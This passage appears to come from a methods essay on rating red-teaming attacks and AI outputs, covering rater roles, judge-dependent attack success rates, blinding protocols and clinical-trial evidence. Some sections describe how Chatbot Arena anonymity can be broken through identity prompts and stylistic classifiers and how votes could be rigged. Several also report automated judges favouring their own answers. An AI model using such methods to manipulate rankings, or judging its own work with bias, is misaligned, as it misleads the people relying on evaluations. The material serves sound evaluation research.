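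IMDA, a Singapore government agency, separated the two jobs even more sharply in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, an exercise on cultural bias. Red-teamers competed under a scoring system, while annotators received training and a written guide to borderline cases.

Seventeen of the red-teamers in the Anthropic data came from Upwork, like the reviewers, and the public dataset marks their attacks. If the gap persisted for those attacks, recruitment would be a less likely cause. But the dataset includes the red-teamers' ratings and only topic tags from the reviewers, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

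### Who the rater is

Raters can also disagree because of their experiences outside the transcript. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. When an attack tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group usually rated the result. The researchers also collected ratings from people outside the group for comparison.

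Raters from the targeted group said that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other raters. The 39% is uncertain because the paper's text gives 30% instead, and the table that lists 39% also lists 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the combined figure can't be lower than 41%. When the two rules were considered separately, only the difference for hate speech (50% against 41%) was statistically significant.

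Only 17% of the conversations had raters from both inside and outside the targeted group, so this is not a strict fixed-response comparison either. Most of the difference comes from conversations that were similar but not identical. Even so, the two kinds of rater apparently noticed different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the user said something hateful and the model failed to challenge it.

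A six-point difference in how often people report a violation could lower their agreement by up to six points. The gap between red-teamers and reviewers in the Anthropic data is about that size, so a difference in who the raters were could in principle account for all of it.

Raters in *STAR* also disagreed about responsibility. When the model followed the rule at first and broke it later, some blamed the attacker for forcing or tricking it. A rater with that view could read the same words as the others and still not call the result a model failure. Clearer instructions might settle that disagreement, but better information about the conversation wouldn't.

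The design of *STAR* allows a better comparison of red-teamers and reviewers than the Anthropic data. Before annotators saw a conversation, the red-teamer recorded whether the model had broken the rule. Of the 313 participants, 225 attacked the model and 286 annotated conversations, so at least 198 did both, though never for the same conversation. Comparing these people's ratings of their own conversations with their ratings of other people's would remove most differences in recruitment and pay.

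### Taking part and reading afterwards

Outside red-teaming, several studies have compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only read it. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations in which people acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the conversation. Other workers later rated the same conversations from the text. For individual conversations, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.32.

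Much of that mismatch may be noise. The readers barely agreed with each other (chance-corrected agreement was at most 0.11). Even if they shared the participants' view on average, the mean rating of three such readers could correlate with the participants' ratings at only about 0.5. GPT-4, given the same text and detailed instructions, reached 0.58, so at least some of what the human readers missed was in the transcript.

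A Turing test has the advantage of a correct answer. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 500 conversations in which an interrogator had tried to tell whether they were talking to a person or a program. The interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while people who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. Interrogators could ask about whatever made them suspicious, and they saw how long each reply took. But they were recruited through social media, while the readers were university students, which Rathi and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the difference.

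Taking part can also mislead people. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solving crosswords found one model more helpful than the others, although it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. Sometimes taking part makes no visible difference to ratings. *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, compared 1,358 ratings that people gave their own recorded exchanges with 380 ratings by stand-ins for participants who had dropped out. After adjustment for translation quality and other factors, the averages differed by 0.009 points (p = 0.87). Raters with similar averages could still disagree about individual exchanges, as they did about relevance in the film recommendations.

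### When success rates depend on the judge

Red-teaming reports usually reduce these ratings to an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 reported this rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Thirteen used human annotators. Most relied on a classifier or an automated judge, often one with a built-in definition of harm.

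The choice of rating already affected the conclusions of Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack according to a preference model's scores, but the red-teamers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The researchers had trained the RLHF models to do well on preference-model scores, so the good results were partly due to that training. The preference model had also learned from the red-teamers' choices between replies, so it is a poor independent check on their judgments.

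Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why even a fairly accurate judge can rank systems wrongly. Let α be the true share of attempts that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

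In their example, half of the attempts on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attempts and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

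Wan and colleagues found real cases of this. They applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The main comparison used 520 responses from each model, which one of the researchers labeled by hand. The table shows results for two of the judges, with some counts calculated from the reported rates and errors.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the human label | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
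| HarmBench classifier: successes caught | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier: false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| HarmBench classifier: measured rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation: successes caught | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation: false alarms | 11 | 34 |
| OpenAI Moderation: measured rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-3 look safer because it misses more of Llama-3's harmful responses, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama-3 look less safe because of false alarms. It reads the response without the request, and 32 of its 34 false alarms for Llama-3 were apparently refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or other weapons. Seeing the requests would probably have corrected these ratings.

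These reversals involve small differences. The gap found by the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and the human labels come from one person. When Wan and colleagues compared two attack methods instead of two models, every judge ranked them in the same order, with gaps of at least 58 percentage points. Success rates can therefore support conclusions about large differences even when judges are unreliable.

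Differences in counting rules cause similar problems. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing a rate based on one response per request with a rate based on several hundred, where a request counts as successful if any response is harmful. The Anthropic project has the same problem on a smaller scale because it generated two replies per turn. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 34% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply with one reply per turn, and 57% would with two.

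The formula implies that if red-teamers who rate their own attacks overclaim to a constant degree, every system's measured attack success rate will rise, but the ranking of systems will usually stay the same. The ranking could change if the tendency to overclaim varies between systems, for instance if people lower their standards after an hour with a model that keeps refusing.

### An experiment with writers, watchers and readers

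Having someone other than the red-teamer rate the transcript is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether taking part changes ratings. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write, watch or only read the same exchange. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023) comes close to part of this design. Its participants rated a moderator bot after talking to it, and four other participants rated each conversation after reading it. Adding people who watch would separate the effect of following an exchange live from the effect of writing it.

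| Role | Writes the messages | Sees replies arrive | Knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reader with the plan | No | No | Yes |
| Reader without the plan | No | No | No |

Each role differs from the next in one respect. If writers and watchers gave different ratings, the cause would be writing the messages, which involves effort and a personal stake. If watchers and readers who had the plan gave different ratings, the cause would be seeing the exchange unfold. Comparing readers who had the plan with readers who didn't would show whether knowing the plan matters, which the Anthropic records do not show.

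All participants should come from one pool, receive the same training and hourly pay, and answer the same question at the end. They should take each role in turn, in a random order and on different exchanges, so that differences in how harshly people rate cancel out. The assistant should give one reply per turn, so that writers don't see text that others miss. Two people should fill each reading role for every exchange, so that their disagreement can be used to estimate the ordinary noise in the ratings.

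Researchers would also need a way to tell which ratings are right. The NIST pilot used tasks that would suit this. In one, red-teamers tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series, and in another they tried to make it suggest meals with ingredients the user had ruled out. Anyone with the relevant facts can check whether such an attempt worked. The tasks also don't require anyone to read disturbing material. This matters because the Anthropic reviewers could skip upsetting transcripts, and groups that skip different transcripts are no longer comparable.

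If a writer and a reader disagree on a quarter of exchanges, the experiment would need about 400 exchanges to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points in their success rates. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 800. Both numbers would be somewhat higher if each writer produced several exchanges, because those exchanges would not be independent. The experiment should include at least two models that differ in how easily they give way, with enough exchanges for each to test whether the gap between writers and readers differs between the models.

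## How to blind raters and check that blinding worked

Blinding means hiding from raters any information that should not affect their ratings. What to hide depends on what the rating is meant to measure, so a developer has to write down that purpose before hiding anything. For the coffee transcript, different purposes require hiding different information.

| What the rating should measure | Show | Hide |
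|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the reply | The reply alone | Everything else |
| Fit to the user's request | The question and earlier turns | The user's thanks, the author's name, the earlier score |
| Usefulness to this user | The question, earlier turns and the user's next message | The author's name, the earlier score |
| Whether the reply was reasonable given what the model knew | Everything the model saw | Later turns and facts the model never received |
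| Whether a red-teamer's plan worked | The transcript and the plan | The red-teamer's own score |

Hiding all context from raters would often make their ratings worse, even though it would be simpler. Raters need the earlier turns to tell whether a film fits the user's request, and the user's profile to tell whether health advice is dangerous for that user. *Fool's gold?* (Anand, Norrie and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar concern about medical trials, warning that blinding can make a trial unnecessarily complex or lead to results that no longer address the clinical question.

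Deciding whether to hide an author's name is harder, because the name can help raters judge claims they can't check but can also bias the rest of the rating. One solution is to have raters judge the reply without the name, then show them the name and ask separately how much they trust the reply's claims. Only the first judgment counts toward quality. Giving raters a reference text may work better, since they need the name less once they can check the facts.

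### The protocol step by step

Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined several standard blinding steps. Five models answered 25 prompts and then ranked the answers. Khan removed names and, where possible, formatting typical of a particular model, labelled the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on in a new random order for each judge, and stored the key separately.

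Removing names is the best-supported blinding step, since swapping source labels often changes ratings of the same text. Metadata also needs to be removed, because a filename alone can change an automated judge's score. Popov saved documents as plain Markdown text because richer formats carry more metadata. Any phrase in which a model names itself needs to be removed from every version that raters will compare. Otherwise the blinded and unblinded groups read different texts, as may have happened in the Norwegian study of mental health advice.

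Each response then needs a code, preferably a new random one for every item. A permanent code such as "Model B" hides the model's name, but raters can still form an opinion of Model B over a long session. Sequential codes, like Khan's, may also suggest a ranking. Khan used codes throughout, so we can't tell from the results how much they helped.

Shuffling the answers separately for each rater keeps any one model from always benefiting from its position. Individual verdicts remain biased, but over many verdicts the bias falls about equally on every model. Shuffling is the practical choice for long lists, which have too many possible orders to try them all. Eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Ansari and colleagues shuffled eight medical answers for each judge, then estimated the effect of each position and subtracted it. This left their average result unchanged, which suggests shuffling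 had already balanced the positions.

In red-teaming, someone other than the attack's author should decide whether the attack worked, because a person who earns money or points for successful attacks has a reason to count doubtful ones. This argument is better than the evidence, which is indirect because Anthropic's red-teamers and reviewers differed in more than their roles.

Raters should also record their own rating before they see a model's suggestion or an earlier score. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues compared raters with and without suggestions, so it is more direct evidence for hiding suggestions than for showing them late. Still, a suggestion can't affect a rating that has already been recorded, and comparing that rating with the final one shows how far the suggestion moved the rater. For automated judges, leaving out earlier scores is safer, since a warning to ignore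 them did not reliably work.

An automated judge needs a new session for each item, containing only the instructions, the response and the context on the "show" list. A new session matters most when a model rates its own work, where Khullar and colleagues found the strongest self-attribution bias. For errors the model had not made itself, Song found that a new session had no clear benefit over a single review in the original session.

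### Swapping the order and averaging

With only two answers, a developer can collect verdicts in both orders and average them, but the result depends on the method of averaging. Suppose raters with no position bias would prefer answer A 73% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 1, and that appearing first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds.

| | Log-odds for A | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 1 + 1 = 2 | 88% |
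| A shown second | 1 − 1 = 0 | 50% |
| Mean of the two percentages | | 69% |
| Mean of the two log-odds | 1 | 73% |

The mean of the percentages is too low because a shift in log-odds changes a percentage less when it is already near 100%. Showing A first raises its share by 15 points, while showing it second lowers it by 23. A larger position effect increases the error. If position shifted the log-odds by 2, the two orders would give 95% and 27%, with a mean of 61%.

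To average correctly, the developer converts each share p to log-odds with ln(p / (1 − p)), takes the mean m, and converts it back to a share with 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The position effect raises the log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so it cancels whatever its size.

Averaging percentages still gives the right winner in each pair, because A's mean share is above 50% whenever its true advantage is positive. But a leaderboard also uses the margins. If the position effect is larger for some pairs than for others, averaging shrinks the margins by different amounts, which can change the ranking.

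Another option is to keep only the pairs on which both orders produce the same winner, but this overstates the margin. If the two verdicts in the example are independent, A wins both 44% of the time, B wins both 6% of the time, and the other half are split. A therefore wins 88% of the remaining pairs. Dropping the split pairs cancels the position effect but doubles A's log-odds advantage from 1 to 2, so the developer has to halve it. Counting each split pair as half a win for each answer instead gives 69% again.

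A single verdict in each order gives a share of 0% or 100%, which has infinite log-odds, so the log-odds can't be averaged. The developer needs repeated verdicts, the judge's probabilities for each answer, or a Bradley–Terry model with a position term, fitted to all the comparisons. Human raters may remember a pair they have already judged, so it is better to show each order to a different half of the raters.

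### When the writing reveals the author

In the medical rankings, judges favored their own answers even though the order was random and the names were hidden. Such self-preference could have affected the results of Khan's study, where each judge ranked its own answers along with the others, so one in five of the rankings a model received came from itself. A model that placed its own answers one place too high would raise its average score by 0.2 points, more than the 0.11-point gap between the two leading models, Claude (3.49) and Grok (3.38). Dropping each judge's ranking of its own answers would remove this advantage, and using judges from other model families would also remove any preference for related models.

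Chatbot Arena's anonymous voting is the largest deployed test of hiding model names from raters. The simplest way to break the anonymity is to ask a model who it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used prompts such as "Who are you?" to identify 64 unreleased models from ten providers, while 14 others remained unidentified. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so asking directly does little to help someone change the ranking.

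Recognizing a model by its style is harder for Arena to prevent. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested 22 models. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 responses from a target model and 50 from the others, and trained a simple classifier on most of them. They tested it on the remaining responses, where guessing would be 50% accurate. For English prompts and the seven models shown in detail, classifiers using only how often each word appeared identified the target with 92% to 96% accuracy. Those using only the response's length in words were 67% to 78% accurate. With the best choice of prompts, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

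This accuracy applies to someone who chooses a prompt in advance and has already studied how the models answer it. Even with high accuracy, most flagged responses can come from other models when the target is rare. If the target wrote 1% of the responses on the site, and the classifier flags 95% of the target's responses and 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the flagged responses would be the target's.

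An attacker could still change the rankings with enough votes. In a simulation, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes and, because the model seldom appeared, about 206,000 prompts. Arena knew of no such attempts when the paper came out. It already had bot protection and rate limits, and it was adding logins and a test to block automated users. These defenses make it harder to cast many votes without making the responses any harder to recognize.

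*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a classifier on responses from Arena. For prompts it had not seen in training, it correctly identified 161 of 180 responses from three models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier that combined several kinds of stylistic evidence told apart two models from the same family 61% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *InterPol* (2026) describes anonymity as central to Arena's reliability and warns that it fails when people can infer a model from its responses.

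An attacker may not need to train a classifier. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) tests two ways to identify a target model's responses, using a public set of 100,000 Arena votes. For an open model, it calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of the response. For a closed model, it gives the model the same prompt and compares the two texts. Both methods work with any prompt, so an attacker could vote on ordinary-looking conversations. A quarter of the responses in the test came from the target, so a method that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time.

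Classifiers can find patterns that people miss. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell whether a person or a language model had written a news text. This is weak evidence that casual Arena voters are mostly blind to which model wrote a response, because a regular user of two chatbots might learn to tell them apart without being able to tell either from a journalist.

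Automated judges may be better than people at recognizing a model by its writing style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports that earlier work considered removing names from prompts sufficient as long as no dedicated classifier of the models' writing existed, and it presents such a classifier. Developers could hide more of the style by rewriting every response in the same format, and Khan asked for short answers in plain text. But good formatting can make a response more helpful, so standardizing it may remove some of the quality that the rating should measure.

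### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding for much longer. In a clinical trial, an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may judge their recovery more generously. The best evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, which is the medical counterpart of a fixed-response design.

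*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, with 4,391 patients in total. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. The review compared the assessors' *odds ratios*, here the odds of failure in treated patients divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favors the treatment. The odds ratios from unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). At that average, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.50 according to blinded assessors would have one of 0.32 according to unblinded assessors.

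Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures in the control group and 35% fewer among treated patients. The extra leniency toward treated patients made the treatment look better, whereas equal leniency toward both groups would have mostly cancelled out in the comparison.

In a typical trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. A few wrong safety labels could have a similar effect. Suppose two models each give 10 unsafe responses in 100, and a rater who knows which model wrote each response overlooks three of the unsafe ones from a favorite. The rater would agree with a blinded colleague on 197 of 200 labels, yet the favorite would appear to have a 30% lower rate of unsafe responses. High agreement with a blinded rater is therefore weak evidence that knowing the model didn't bias the labels.

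The ratio also varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials. Each trial had at least one other difference that could have affected the comparison, such as assessors from different professions or a delay between the two assessments.

A later study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020), cast doubt on how much blinding matters. It compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), so unblinded trials did not report larger benefits. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which also compared different trials, found a ratio of 1.00 for side effects in 858 trials.

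These results don't necessarily contradict the 2012 review, because trials that skip blinding also differ from blinded trials in other ways. For example, they may recruit a wider range of patients and supervise treatment less strictly, which would make a treatment look less effective and could offset the assessors' generosity. On the other hand, few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may not be typical. Moustgaard and colleagues could not tell whether blinding matters less than people had thought or their method had missed its effect, and they recommended that trials continue to use blinding. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, also raise concerns about how the 2020 study selected and classified its trials.

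Reviewers still disagree about how certain the evidence is. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, found a ratio of 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the evidence as high certainty. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rated the evidence as moderate certainty for within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes and low certainty for between-trial comparisons.

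For ratings of AI responses, the comparisons within trials are more relevant because they keep what is being judged the same. The size of the effect may not carry over, though, because clinicians often hope that a new treatment works, while a crowdworker may not care which model wins. A developer's own staff probably do care, so blinding matters more when they are the raters.

### Asking raters to guess

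A developer can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess what they were not told. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three ways of scoring the guesses. The most informative for two sources is *Bang's blinding index*, which has a separate value for each source:

index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

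Raters may answer "don't know", and those answers count in the total. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. Researchers usually consider a value between −0.2 and 0.2 acceptable.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* used this index. Cardiologists reviewed heart measurements without knowing whether an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound imaging) had made them. Of the 1,740 AI measurements, they guessed the source correctly for 557 and wrongly for 427, and were unsure about 756. The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07. For the sonographers' measurements, it was 0.09.

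The blinding worked by the usual standard, but it was not perfect. Of the 1,975 definite guesses about either source, 57% were correct, more than chance would explain if the guesses were independent. The standard's cutoff of 0.2 is a convention, and even slightly imperfect blinding could matter when two models are rated closely.

The index also gives a rough estimate of the remaining bias. It assumes that a guess affects the rating as much as a real label would, that the two guesses have equal and opposite effects, and that unsure raters are unaffected. Under these assumptions, the average of the two indices is the share of the label's effect that survives blinding. In the cardiology trial, that share was about 8%. The human and AI labels in *Label Effects* moved trust scores apart by 0.13 points, so the same share would leave a difference of about 0.01 points.

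A leak of this size couldn't explain the trial's main result. The cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers', a gap of 10.4 points. If they had always changed measurements they attributed to a sonographer and never those they attributed to AI, the gap would have been only about 8 points.

Both indices are necessary because raters may guess the same source every time. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Patients' beliefs were nearly the same in both groups, so they could have done little to bias the comparison. Similarly, raters who assume every response comes from ChatGPT are still blind to which of two models wrote each one.

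An older measure, the James index, runs from 0 to 1 (perfect blinding) and depends heavily on how many people answer "don't know". If 15 people in each group of 100 guess correctly and the other 85 answer "don't know", the index is 0.85, which counts as success even though every definite guess was right. Publishing the counts lets readers spot such cases.

A serious objection to testing blinding at all is that guesses about who received which treatment can reflect expectations rather than a leak. In a stroke trial, clinicians expected the drug sulfinpyrazone to work better than aspirin, so they guessed that patients who did well had received it. Aspirin actually worked better, and their guesses revealed nothing about a leak. David Sackett, an influential critic of such tests, used this case to argue against them, and the main reporting guidelines for clinical trials later stopped recommending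 them.

AI raters, like human raters, can guess which model wrote an answer from how good it is. A rater who believes that Claude writes the best answers will attribute the best answer to Claude, and will often be right if Claude really is better. Raters could then guess correctly even if their ratings were unbiased. Analyzing the guesses separately for pairs that raters considered equally good would reduce this problem, since quality gives no clue in those pairs.

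Webster and colleagues accept that guesses can mislead, but they still recommend collecting them and asking people why they made them. A reason such as "it mentioned its developer" points to a leak that the protocol should have caught, whereas "it was the better answer" does not. They also describe a trial in which vitamin C seemed to treat colds, but many participants had recognized it by its sour taste, and those who had not showed no benefit. Asking too early can make raters suspicious and unblind them, so they should guess only after submitting all their ratings.

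For automated judges, an index of zero on a guessing test would show that the judge didn't know the author, but it would not rule out self-preference.

### A label-change audit

The most direct way to find out whether a label affects ratings is to change it and collect the ratings again. In the coffee transcript, raters could judge whether the reply is safe once with the label "Model B" and once with "Registered dietitian". The audit needs a random sample of real items and these steps:

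1. Have each rater label each item under both source labels on separate occasions, with half of the items starting under each.
2. Have the same raters label a separate sample twice under an unchanged label, to measure ordinary inconsistency.
3. Count the flips from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe separately.

If the source label has no effect, ratings should change from safe to unsafe about as often as from unsafe to safe. Suppose that, in a sample of 390 items, 12% change from safe to unsafe and 6% change the other way, or about 47 items against 23. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 0.6% of audits. This comparison, called McNemar's test, ignores the items whose rating stayed the same, because they contain no information about direction.

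The developer should choose the sample size beforehand. If u and v are the expected shares of flips in the two directions, the number of items needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level is about

n = [1.96√(u + v) + 0.84√(u + v − (u − v)²)]² / (u − v)²

With u = 0.12 and v = 0.06, this gives about 390 items. An audit of that size would detect a real difference of 12% against 6% four times out of five, compared with only about three times in ten for an audit of 100 items. Smaller effects need many more items, about 1,300 for flips of 9% against 6%. More items are also needed if a few raters supply most of the ratings, because one person's flips are not independent.

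Using the same items under both source labels saves a lot of work. With a different set of items for each label, the developer would need about 960 items per label to detect a rise in the unsafe rate from 30% to 36%.

A source label can affect individual ratings even when equal numbers flip in each direction, because opposite effects on different items can cancel out, as Popov found with filenames. The sample with an unchanged source label helps detect this. If 9% of ratings flip in each direction when the source changes, but only 5% do when it stays the same, the source is probably affecting individual ratings even though the overall unsafe rate hasn't changed.

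If an audit finds an effect, hiding the label and collecting the affected ratings again is more reliable than subtracting the effect from the published rate. In the example, the unsafe rate rose by 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10, and the effect may differ from one model to another.
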